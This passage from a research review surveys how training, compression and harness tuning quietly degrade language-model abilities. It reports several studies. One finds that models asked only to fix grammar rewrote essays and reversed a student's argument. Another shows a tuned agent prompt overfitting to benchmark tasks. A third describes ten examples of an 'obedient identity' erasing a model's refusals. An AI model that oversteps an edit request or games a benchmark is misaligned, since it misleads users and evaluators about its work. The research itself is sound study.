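Without the penalty for straying, any length penalty made the model choose the shorter form almost every time. For the two constructions with an optional "that", it did so in over 98% of cases. People vary their choice and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

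When there was no length penalty either, some runs ended up always using the short form and others ended up never using it. With a length penalty, all the runs changed in the same direction, as we would expect if the penalty caused the change rather than drift.

A penalty for straying, with weight $\beta$, made the change more gradual. At the theoretical optimum, saving $\Delta$ tokens multiplies the odds of the shorter form by $e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose a model originally leaves out "that" half the time. With $\beta$ at 0.04, as in the experiment, it would end up leaving it out this often:

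| Length penalty per token ($\lambda$) | Share of sentences without "that" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 92% |

A small length penalty could have a much larger effect under standard GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose all the answers in a group are correct, half are one token shorter than the rest, and the penalty is 0.01 per token. The advantages are +0.005 and −0.005 before the division and +1 and −1 after it, the same as if half the answers had passed and half had failed. Clark and colleagues left out the division because it would have inflated the effect of small differences in length.

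The preference for short forms also spread to constructions the model wasn't trained on. The model became more likely to drop "that" from phrases like "sure that the door was locked". But of four less closely related constructions, only one changed, and only when the model was trained without the penalty for straying. In that case, the model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house". The three that didn't change included shortening "in order to" to "to".

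So a length penalty can unintentionally change a model's grammar, and the change can spread a little. The experiment doesn't show that this happened to frontier models. Clark and colleagues couldn't observe those models during training, and they didn't test whether the penalty produces stacked nouns, nouns used as verbs or inanimate subjects, which are more distinctive of AI prose than a missing "that". The output was also a single sentence, whereas a coding agent reports on hours of work.

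### Clearer writing in Claude Opus 5.5

Clark and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, with its predecessor, Opus 5. They used seven measures of difficulty in three settings, and Opus 5.5 scored lower in 19 of the 21 comparisons. In eight of those 19, the 95% intervals didn't overlap. The measures come from the same texts, so the 19 results are weaker evidence than 19 separate experiments would be. But the change appeared in chat, code and essays, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

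Early users also noticed an improvement. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged users' concerns about how Opus 5 communicated. One tester called "verbose, hard-to-follow output" their biggest frustration with frontier models and said that Opus 5.5 fixed it. Anthropic chose which testers to quote, so the testers' praise is weak evidence of how typical users felt, but it is consistent with the measurements.

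The clearer model was also more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports gains over Opus 5 in coding, mathematical and scientific reasoning, and long professional tasks. A week later, the company released a smaller model, Sonnet 5.5. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes the model's writing as clearer than the previous generation's, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 10.3% to 70.6%. A model can therefore get better at coding without writing dense prose.

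These releases also cast some doubt on the idea that saving tokens is to blame. Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, partly because it uses fewer tokens. A model can save tokens by trying fewer approaches that fail, without shortening its explanations. Developers who want cheaper models could penalise the length of a model's intermediate work but not that of its final message.

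The repair was only partial, because Opus 5.5 is one of the nine models that used rare combinations and inanimate subjects more often than the students did. The comparison also can't show what Anthropic changed in training, or whether the company worked on these features directly.

### Hard to read, or just too familiar?

Readers may dislike AI prose because they have seen its mannerisms too often, even if they understand it. The Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, makes a similar point about Clark and colleagues' features, that a single flourish is refreshing but a continuous stream of them is tiresome. If this explains the complaints, replacing the phrases a model overuses could win readers back, but only until they tired of the new ones.

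*AI Tells* (2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, offers some evidence. It compared articles by ten models with human articles from before ChatGPT, on 9,974 matched topics. A "tell" was any word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model used at least twice as often as people did, subject to some minimum frequencies.

| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 2.92 | 0.015 |
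| Score for mannered prose (people: 6.65) | 16.75 | 10.57 |
| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 |

Em dashes fell by 99%, to far below the human rate, but the total number of tells of AI writing fell by only 4%. New habits had replaced some of the old ones. Opus 5 wrote "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, which wrote "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026), Graphite's chief AI officer guesses that developers test for well-known tells and try to remove them. If so, the em dash is a small case of Goodhart's law, because once developers target it, readers can no longer infer much about the rest of the prose from its absence.

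The warm reception of Opus 5.5 fits both explanations, because the model had fewer difficult features and new mannerisms. The score for mannered prose, meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements, doesn't distinguish between them either, because another AI model assigned it and a flourish can be both hard to follow and tiresome.

Newcomers are more informative, since they can't be tired of a style they have never seen. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng discusses "Claudish", the nickname for the compressed English of Claude and other coding agents, with terms like "load-bearing" and "gated on". He finds it surprisingly hard to read for people who haven't spent much time with such agents, and easier once they know the style, which is the opposite of what the familiarity explanation predicts. This is one professor's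 observation, though a popular one, since his tool for translating Claudish had over a million views.

Both explanations are probably partly right, because familiarity can make a phrase both easier to understand and more irritating. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same passages to newcomers and heavy users of AI, then measuring reading time, comprehension and annoyance. The results would help developers choose a remedy, since replacing overused phrases would do little for a newcomer who can't follow the sentence.

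### Grammar edits that change the meaning

Prose can read smoothly and still fail the person who asked for it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people ask a model to edit their work. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had received an expert's comments and revised the essay. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with five kinds of request, from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar.

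Even when asked for minimal edits, the models changed the text far more than the students did, using 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, which removed much of the personal voice. In one draft, a student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America isn't ready. The new sentence is grammatical, but its reason contradicts its conclusion.

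The researchers measured such changes across all the essays by turning each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The students' revisions changed these numbers a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions changed them much more and mostly in the same direction. The numbers also depend on wording, so a large change doesn't prove that an essay's argument changed. The examples are stronger evidence of that, but the researchers don't count how many essays ended up with a different conclusion.

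When the researchers left out the expert comments, the models' edits changed the emotional tone even more. This suggests that the models did not go beyond grammar just because the comments often concerned content.

This study compares models with people, so it can't show that training made any model a worse editor. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that preference training rewards text that most people find convincing, which may not be what a particular writer meant. If they are right, this problem differs from the one Clark and colleagues describe, and a model trained to write shorter dependencies and more common phrases might still change a student's argument.

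A developer who measures only user satisfaction might miss the problem. In a second experiment, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Those who relied on it heavily found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access did, yet they were about as satisfied. The share of essays that took no side was also 69% higher among heavy users, though people chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

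AI graders may also pay too little attention to clarity. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a major AI conference. They chose papers that had one review by a person and one that a detection tool classified as AI-written. The human reviewers were 58% more likely to list a lack of clarity as a weakness. If models are similarly lenient when they grade one another's prose, a developer who uses them to reward readable writing may get less of it than the scores suggest.

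## How small losses accumulate across stages

A developer who compares each new version of a model only with the version before it may approve a slight loss of clarity several times in a row. Each loss can be too small to distinguish from chance, even if the total would be obvious to anyone who compared the latest version with the first.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a 500-item test of an ability that its developers rarely measure, then loses 3% of its current score at each of five stages. Its final score is $80 \times 0.97^5 \approx 68.7\%$. The table compares each version with the one before it and with the first. The standard errors are calculated as if the scores came from independent samples, and the standard error for the first comparison is about 2.6 points.

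| After stage | Score | Drop from previous version | In standard errors | Drop from first version | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 75.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 73.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 68.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 11.3 | 4.1 |

A rule that blocks any drop of more than two standard errors would let all five stages through if the developers compared each version of the model with the previous one. The same rule would block the model at the third stage if they compared each version with the first.

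Developers can reduce the noise by comparing the two versions item by item, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Both versions answer the same questions, so only the items on which their results differ matter. If the results differ on 50 of the 500 items, the standard error falls from 2.6 points to 1.4. Even then, a 2.4-point drop means that the new version gets 31 items newly wrong and 19 newly right, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Detecting such a drop four times out of five takes roughly 1,100 items with this method, compared with 3,600 when comparing only the overall scores. With large enough test sets, Kübler and colleagues detected drops as small as 0.3%.

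A stricter approach is to require evidence that each stage's loss is smaller than a stated margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculates that establishing that a compressed model is within 2 points of the original typically takes 1,855 items. But five stages that each meet this standard could still lose almost 10 points between them. To limit the total to 2 points, each stage would need a margin of 0.4, which takes 25 times as many items, or about 46,000. Comparing the last version directly with the first would take far fewer items, even if five stages change more answers than compression does.

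Medical researchers call a similar problem biocreep. If drug B is almost as good as drug A, and drug C is almost as good as drug B, C may be noticeably worse than A. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper about migraine trials, recommends basing the margin, which is the loss a trial permits, partly on the original drug's results against a placebo. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated which treatments the margins in 174 real trials would let through. If 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard one, about 52% of those that passed would be worse too. The 69% is an assumption, so the simulation doesn't show that medicines are getting worse.

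Losses add up like this only if the stages tend to change the ability in the same direction. If each stage were equally likely to raise or lower it by 3%, the average change would be close to zero, and a typical model would end up about 7% better or worse. Measurements are needed to tell whether a large loss happens, because the arithmetic shows only how one could escape notice.

### Different teams, different baselines

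When different teams handle different stages, they are less likely to compare later versions of the model with the first. Each later team watches its own scores and treats the model it receives as the baseline. An ability such as asking clarifying questions also has no early score to compare with later ones, because tests for the early stages, like the *Olmo 3* team's, have to suit a model that isn't yet an assistant.

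Anthropic had trouble detecting small changes in its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2026. It had changed the default amount of reasoning, introduced a caching bug, and told the model to be less verbose. According to Anthropic, each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The company began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through internal use or testing. InfoQ (2026) reports that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the instruction to be less verbose, the same size as the loss in the example above.

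This case shows that a company with extensive tests can miss losses of this size. It isn't an example of erosion through successive stages, because none of these changes involved training and they overlapped instead of building on one another. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar case from the year before, when three infrastructure bugs led to complaints in August 2025 that were also hard to tell from normal variation at first.

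### Forgetting that an average hides

If a model forgets ten facts and learns ten others, its average score stays the same. But knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, as Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They therefore measured sample-wise forgetting, the share of test items that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it.

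Their tests were multiple-choice, so some apparent forgetting is just a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one. To correct for this, they assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among $k$ options. With four options, a guessing model gets one item right for every three it gets wrong. A model with accuracy $a_{\text{pre}}$ before the stage therefore got a share $(1-a_{\text{pre}})/(k-1)$ of the items right by luck. They multiply this by the error rate after the stage and subtract the result from the raw forgetting $F$:

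$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option items and the model gains no new ones, so $F$ is 10 points. The lucky share is $0.20/3 \approx 6.7\%$, and 30% of that is 2 points, which leaves 8 points of forgetting. (The paper's text says about 6, but its formula gives 8.)

The correction may be too small. Under the paper's assumption, a model that scores 80% knows about 73% of the answers and guesses the rest. If it took the test twice with no training in between, about 5% of the items would go from right to wrong by chance. But the formula subtracts only 1.3 points, because it uses the model's overall error rate of 20%, whereas a model that is guessing is wrong 75% of the time. An unchanged model could therefore appear to have forgotten almost 4% of the items. The real figure is probably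 lower, since a model often makes the same guess twice.

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks that cover almost 100 subjects. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting:

- Further pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting in most subjects, and more in models specialised for mathematics.
- Instruction tuning also caused low to moderate forgetting, with more in culture and general knowledge, but brought substantial gains in mathematics.
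- Training base models to reason caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning and brought larger gains.
- Training instruction-tuned models to reason caused little forgetting when it used little data. With more data the results varied. Models trained on a broad mixture did fairly well, while those trained narrowly on code forgot a lot.

Larger models generally forgot less. Earlier studies had often found severe forgetting, but Harmon and colleagues tested training methods that developers actually use. Their results are good evidence against the claim that every new stage destroys much of what a model had learned.

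Some of the forgetting that researchers measured came from how models formatted their answers rather than from lost knowledge. Some coding models answered with a number when the test required a letter, or buried the answer in a program. A user would still find this annoying, but a better prompt might recover the answer.

The study does not rule out a weaker form of accumulation. It compared each model only with the checkpoint that its training started from, so it measured the change at individual stages and not the total across several. Its tests also had fixed answers, so they could miss a model that kept nearly all its facts but became less likely to notice that a request was ambiguous.

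### Following one ability through several stages

The Olmo models allow a more direct test, because their developers publish a checkpoint from every stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had each of 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 write 16 answers to every prompt, then measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained, averaged over 15 tasks, in the version that reasons before answering (Think) and the one that answers directly (Instruct).

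| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% |
| After instruction tuning | 38% | 62% |
| After preference training | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Both models lost about two-thirds of their variety, but unevenly across stages. Almost all of Think's loss came in one stage, and it then regained a little. Instruct's instruction tuning started from the instruction-tuned Think model, so its variety fell from 100% to 38%, rose to 62% and then fell again. A team that compared Instruct after instruction tuning only with that starting point would have recorded a big improvement, although the model still had much less variety than the base.

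Some of this loss was desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also produces fewer kinds of wrong answer. When the researchers counted only correct answers, the fall was 38% as large on MBPP, a coding test, and 83% as large on IFEval. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred each finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though they were much more alike.

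Other abilities mostly improved across the training stages. *How2Everything* (2026) scored models on writing instructions for everyday procedures. OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 10.4 after pretraining, 22.3 after mid-training and 27.4 after post-training. The 1-billion-parameter version rose from 1.6 to 6.4, then slipped to 6.0. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how well Olmo 3's explanations of its answers helped to predict its behaviour. Their predictive value stayed flat or fell between pretraining and the finished base model, then generally rose in post-training, although instruction tuning lowered it for the Instruct model.

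*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports both a gain and a loss in models' ability to recall information from their prompts. In OLMo 2, failures fell from 194 out of 400 in the base model to 58 after instruction tuning, then to 49 and 48 in the next two stages. But when developers trained an Olmo 3 base model directly on code with reinforcement learning, its accuracy on a demanding version of the test fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. This looks like erosion, because an ability outside the code reward got worse. However, the evidence is a single training run, with no comparison run of the same length on something other than code.

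So the evidence from complete chains doesn't support a general rule that unmeasured abilities decline from stage to stage. But that evidence comes from one family of fairly small models, and none of these studies measured whether the models asked for missing information.

### Losses inherited from other models

A model can also inherit a loss from another model. Many developers now train on text that earlier models wrote, and such text made up most of the mid-training data in the Solar Open project. Suppose a teacher model used to ask a clarifying question for 70 of 100 ambiguous requests but now asks for only 55. A new model that learns from its answers will probably ask about as rarely. Its developers would see this as an improvement, because their own base model never had the habit.

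Karouzos and colleagues' results are consistent with this kind of inheritance. Think's instruction tuning used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Variety fell on all 15 tasks, and by almost 80% on two tests that included contested questions and common misconceptions. Instruct then learned from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety.

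The researchers infer that the narrow choice of teachers mattered, but the two sets of examples also differed in other ways. Instruct's examples, for example, left out the written reasoning and taught the model to use software functions. A cleaner test would train copies of one model on the same number of answers to the same prompts, varying only how many teachers wrote them. Inheriting from a teacher can also help, since a good teacher can pass on abilities the new model lacked. But a developer who chooses teachers for their benchmark scores has no particular reason to expect them to be good at anything else.

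### What compression removes

Developers usually compress a model after all this training, and they often justify it with a small change in average score. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) found much larger losses in human evaluations than in automatic tests. They stored the numbers in a 103-billion-parameter model at 4 bits each instead of 16. Automatic scores fell by 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese, while human evaluators' ratings on 150 difficult prompts in each language fell by 16.6% in French and 16.0% in Japanese.

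These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the damage was ten or fifty times larger. The human figures are relative falls in the compressed model's win rate from the 50% expected of two identical models, so a fall of 16% means that it won about 42% of comparisons. It could have lost many of the others by a small margin. With 150 prompts, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so each result is only about two standard errors from a tie. French and Japanese were also the worst cases, and the average fall across the four languages other than English was 10.5% on the difficult prompts and 4.1% on easier ones. People still noticed a difference that barely showed in the automatic scores, but its size is uncertain.

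More recent studies suggest that moderate compression is often safe. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had an AI judge rate answers from 1 to 7, after checking that its ratings did not differ between two sets of answers from the same unmodified model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 4-bit storage made a difference of at most 0.3 points. With 3-bit storage, the loss depended on the task: 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems, 0.5 on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. A developer who tested only the word problems would have missed most of the damage. On the same material, the 3-bit method lowered the ratings of a model from Meta by 1.8 points and those of the one from Alibaba by 0.7.

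Model size also seems to affect how much compression harms a model. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no significant extra harm to languages other than English in a 70-billion-parameter model, though it used only automatic tests, the kind that Marchisio and colleagues found insensitive. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites a comparison in which heavier compression left a 14-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score at 89% but reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 59.1% to 46.5%. The paper's own experiments found that heavily compressed small models still used rare words they could no longer define, so their writing might look normal despite the loss.

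*ACE-Compression* (2026) also found that broad exam knowledge survived better than finer abilities. On a Chinese exam, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 88.2% before compression and between 87.0% and 87.7% after three kinds of 4-bit compression. Knowledge tied to particular roles was preserved less evenly. Removing some of a model's connections did more damage than storing its numbers less precisely.

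An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual answers. Singh found that, across 1,707 published comparisons, the typical share of items that changed between right and wrong was about five times the net change in score. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, the two models got different items right. Kübler and colleagues note that answers often flip even without compression, so not all of these changes are damage. But someone who relies on a particular answer can't assume it is still right because the average is unchanged. None of the 16 claims of equivalence that Singh audited was based on a margin of acceptable loss set in advance.

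### Tuning the harness to the test

Engineers can overfit an agent's harness to a benchmark without changing the model. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether improvements on one set of tasks carry over to the next. They used three automatic methods to tune the harness of a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. GEPA rewrote the agent's prompt, Meta Harness edited its control code, and RELAI-VCL could change both. The researchers then tested each tuned agent on ten new tasks before tuning it again on all 22.

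| Agent | 12 tasks, after tuning on them | 10 new tasks | All 22, after tuning again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.7% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 77.3% |

GEPA improved the agent on the tasks it had practised but apparently made it worse on new ones. The agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly with lessons about particular tasks. Meta Harness made more general repairs that helped with the new tasks, such as detecting when a command had finished. But Meta Harness's overall pass rate fell after another round of tuning.

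The results for RELAI-VCL suggest that accumulation is avoidable. It rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do, and it was the only method whose agent both beat the untuned one on the new tasks and improved when tuned again. However, the researchers work for the company that makes it. They present it as the only method that helped with unseen tasks, but on the ten new tasks alone Meta Harness did slightly better. (Those figures follow from the pass rates they report for 12 and 22 tasks.)

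The experiment was also very small. Each agent attempted each task twice, so GEPA's fall from 50% to 35% on the new tasks means three fewer successes out of 20. The contents of its prompt are better evidence of overfitting than the score. Testing the model by itself wouldn't reveal the problem, because the overfitting was in the prompt and the model was the same throughout.

### Does coverage fall as agents gain tools?

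Wang and Huang argue that the share of qualities that developers test will shrink towards zero as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, such as whether the agent uses it correctly. Pairs of tools can add more, such as whether the agent passes a customer's address correctly from a database to an email program. If a fixed share $\alpha$ of all pairs interact, an agent with $T$ tools has at least

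$$N(T) = T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

qualities to check. Doubling the number of tools roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Connecting a new tool costs about the same each time, but testing it with every existing tool costs more and more. Unless the testing budget grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, coverage must therefore fall.

The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on $\alpha$ staying constant. The table assumes that developers can test three qualities per tool. In one case, 20% of all pairs interact. In the other, each tool interacts with four others, however many there are.

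| Tools | Qualities if 20% of pairs interact | Coverage | Qualities if each tool has four partners | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 100% | 30 | 100% |
| 50 | 295 | 51% | 150 | 100% |
| 200 | 4,180 | 14% | 600 | 100% |

Wang and Huang rule out the case in which no tools interact, since combining them would then have little point. But they don't rule out the case in which each tool interacts with a limited number of others. They support their assumption by observing that the number of possible channels between parts of a program grows with the square of the number of parts. Software engineers know this too, and try to design programs in which most parts never need to communicate.

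Agents may be harder to contain than ordinary programs, because a language model can copy the output of any tool into any other. A file system or a web browser could plausibly interact with almost every other tool. But most pairs of tools may come up so rarely that a test suite covering few of them still includes nearly all of what users do. The right value of $\alpha$ has to be measured, and it probably differs between a coding agent and an office assistant.

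Wang and Huang also consider the objection that one test of the whole task covers all the interactions at once. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complicated the evaluator is. This is a good argument about one task, but a suite of many tasks produces many scores, and each can depend on a different combination of tools. Whole-task tests may therefore cover more interactions than Wang and Huang suggest, though such tests still miss any fault that doesn't affect whether the agent passes, as with the New York shop's tax export.

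The theory predicts that giving the same model more tools will further reduce its performance on the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. Researchers could test this with current models. Wang and Huang propose the experiment but don't carry it out, so falling coverage is a plausible risk but not yet an observed cause of erosion.

### Which links researchers have measured together

| Part of the chain | How researchers measured it |
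|---|---|
| Pretraining, mid-training and post-training | Together, for how-to instructions in OLMo 2 and explanations in Olmo 3 |
| Instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | Together, for variety of answers in Olmo 3 and recall in OLMo 2 |
| Training stages in Qwen, Llama and related models | Each against its own starting point, for multiple-choice questions |
| Narrow teachers and instruction tuning | Together, but without isolating the effect of the teachers |
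| Compression | Separately, against the finished model |
| Harness tuning | Two rounds together, with the model unchanged |
| More tools | In theory only |

None of these studies follows one ability from the choice of pretraining data to a compressed model in a tuned harness, and multiplying their separate results wouldn't give a reliable total. If compression alone would break 10 items out of 100 and harness tuning alone would also break 10, the two together might break only 10, because they could be the same items, or they might break more than 20. OpenAI judged that the changes in its GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial alone, and Anthropic found that its instruction to be less verbose hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes".

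Researchers could fill much of this gap using the published Olmo 3 checkpoints. They could give the same few thousand ambiguous requests to the model after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, then to a compressed copy, and finally to that copy in a harness tuned for a coding benchmark. Comparing each result with the first would show whether the model had become less likely to ask clarifying questions, and by how much.

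## Whether abilities are erased, suppressed or only left behind

If a finished model asks fewer clarifying questions than an earlier checkpoint, the fix depends on whether the ability is lost or only suppressed. A line in the prompt may bring back a suppressed ability, but a lost one needs more training.

### Tests that tell them apart

The first test is to compare the model with its earlier checkpoint, which shows whether the ability declined or only failed to improve. If the model does ask questions less often than before, four further tests can help to show why.

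| Test | If the ability appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt or add worked examples | The model kept the ability, but ordinary prompts don't bring it out | A better prompt might still work |
| Sample many answers to the same request | The ability is still there but has become unlikely | It is rarer than the number of samples can detect |
| Retrain briefly, then test on different items | Probably suppression, if a model that never had the ability learns more slowly | Fairly good evidence of erasure |
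| Train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity | The information is still there, but the model may be unable to use it | The information may be gone, or in a form the classifier can't read |

Sampling can miss a rare behaviour. If a model asks a question in one answer out of 1,000, there is a 94% chance that 64 sampled answers will contain no questions.

Retraining works best as a test of whether a model has kept facts. One person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's, so if a model starts giving correct birthdays that weren't in the retraining data, it must have kept them. Habits are harder to test this way because a few examples may teach the habit afresh, so the test needs a comparison model that never had the habit.

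### Experiments that brought abilities back

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) can change which task a model infers from a prompt. The model may then respond to an old kind of request as if it were the kind it was fine-tuned on. Palit, Draye and colleagues cite this work in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) as evidence that a different prompt can restore abilities that seemed lost.

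A little retraining can have the same effect. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with a Llama 2 chat model that scored 100% on a test of refusing harmful requests. Training it on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut the score to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. But a model that refused everything would also do well on this test, so the result doesn't show that the model had regained its judgement about what to refuse.

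The same researchers' experiment with invented biographies is more convincing. They taught a model facts about 100,000 people and trained it to answer questions about them, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the facts were gone, they retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training scored 96%. Almost all the apparent forgetting was therefore suppression, though the retraining used hundreds of thousands of questions, far more than a user could put in a prompt.

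Palit and colleagues found suppression and erasure in the same model. They taught it about two groups of invented people, A and B, whose home towns and employers came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose details came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered although A never reappeared in the training data, and then slowly declined. The researchers split the change in the model's scores for the possible answers to each question about A into two parts:

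$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $z_a(t)$ is the set of scores for fact $a$ after $t$ steps, $c(t)$ is the average change across all of A's facts of the same type, and $v_a(t)$ is the part specific to that fact. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline. Early in training, the model had shifted towards B's answers for everyone, which hid the facts it had learned about A. The changes specific to individual facts built up more slowly and did lasting damage.

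A similar collapse occurred when the team trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on new facts. Recall of old facts recovered as training continued if the new facts were randomly chosen details about invented people, but never if they were about real products and their manufacturers. Even then, subtracting the largest single component of the change in each of the model's weight matrices restored most of the old facts, while subtracting a random component of the same size did nothing. So a loss that looks permanent under ordinary training can be mostly suppression. This result comes from one small model, tested only on short factual answers.

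Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, describes a recovery of instruction following. The company trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher. The altered model wrote answers to general prompts, and the reward for each token was

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{student}}$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to that token. Tokens that the original model would have found unlikely therefore became rarer.

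| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained only on documents | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixture had lost, without losing any of the new knowledge. The post reports no such recovery for the model that fell to 45%.

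This shows that the loss took little training to repair, but not that the model had kept the ability. In another experiment in the same post, distillation took under 10 steps to give a base model the mathematical skill that a copy of it had reached after 70 steps of reinforcement learning. A model that recovers an ability quickly may therefore have learned it again.

Thinking Machines also trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers. The model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate, even though the answers contained nothing new to it. This is a clear case of drift, since the training introduced no competing goal.

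### Does RLVR narrow what a model can solve?

The best-known evidence of lasting loss concerns problems that a model can solve only occasionally. Researchers measure success on them with pass@$k$, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt has a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance of solving it at least once.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, the share of training problems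 solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at what it could already do but leaves it unable to solve some other problems that it could solve before.

Large values of $k$ magnify small changes in the chance of success per attempt. If a model's chance of solving a problem falls from 1% to 0.1% per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%. A user who asks only once would almost certainly get a wrong answer in either case.

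Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a base model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted an attempt as correct only if an AI judge also accepted its reasoning, the trained model did better at every $k$ up to 1,024. But lucky answers can't explain all of the original result. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the hardest GSM8K questions that the base model had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where passing all of the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

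Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the range narrows but interpret this differently. They followed individual problems through training and found that some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems became unsolvable, so the total fell. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4%.

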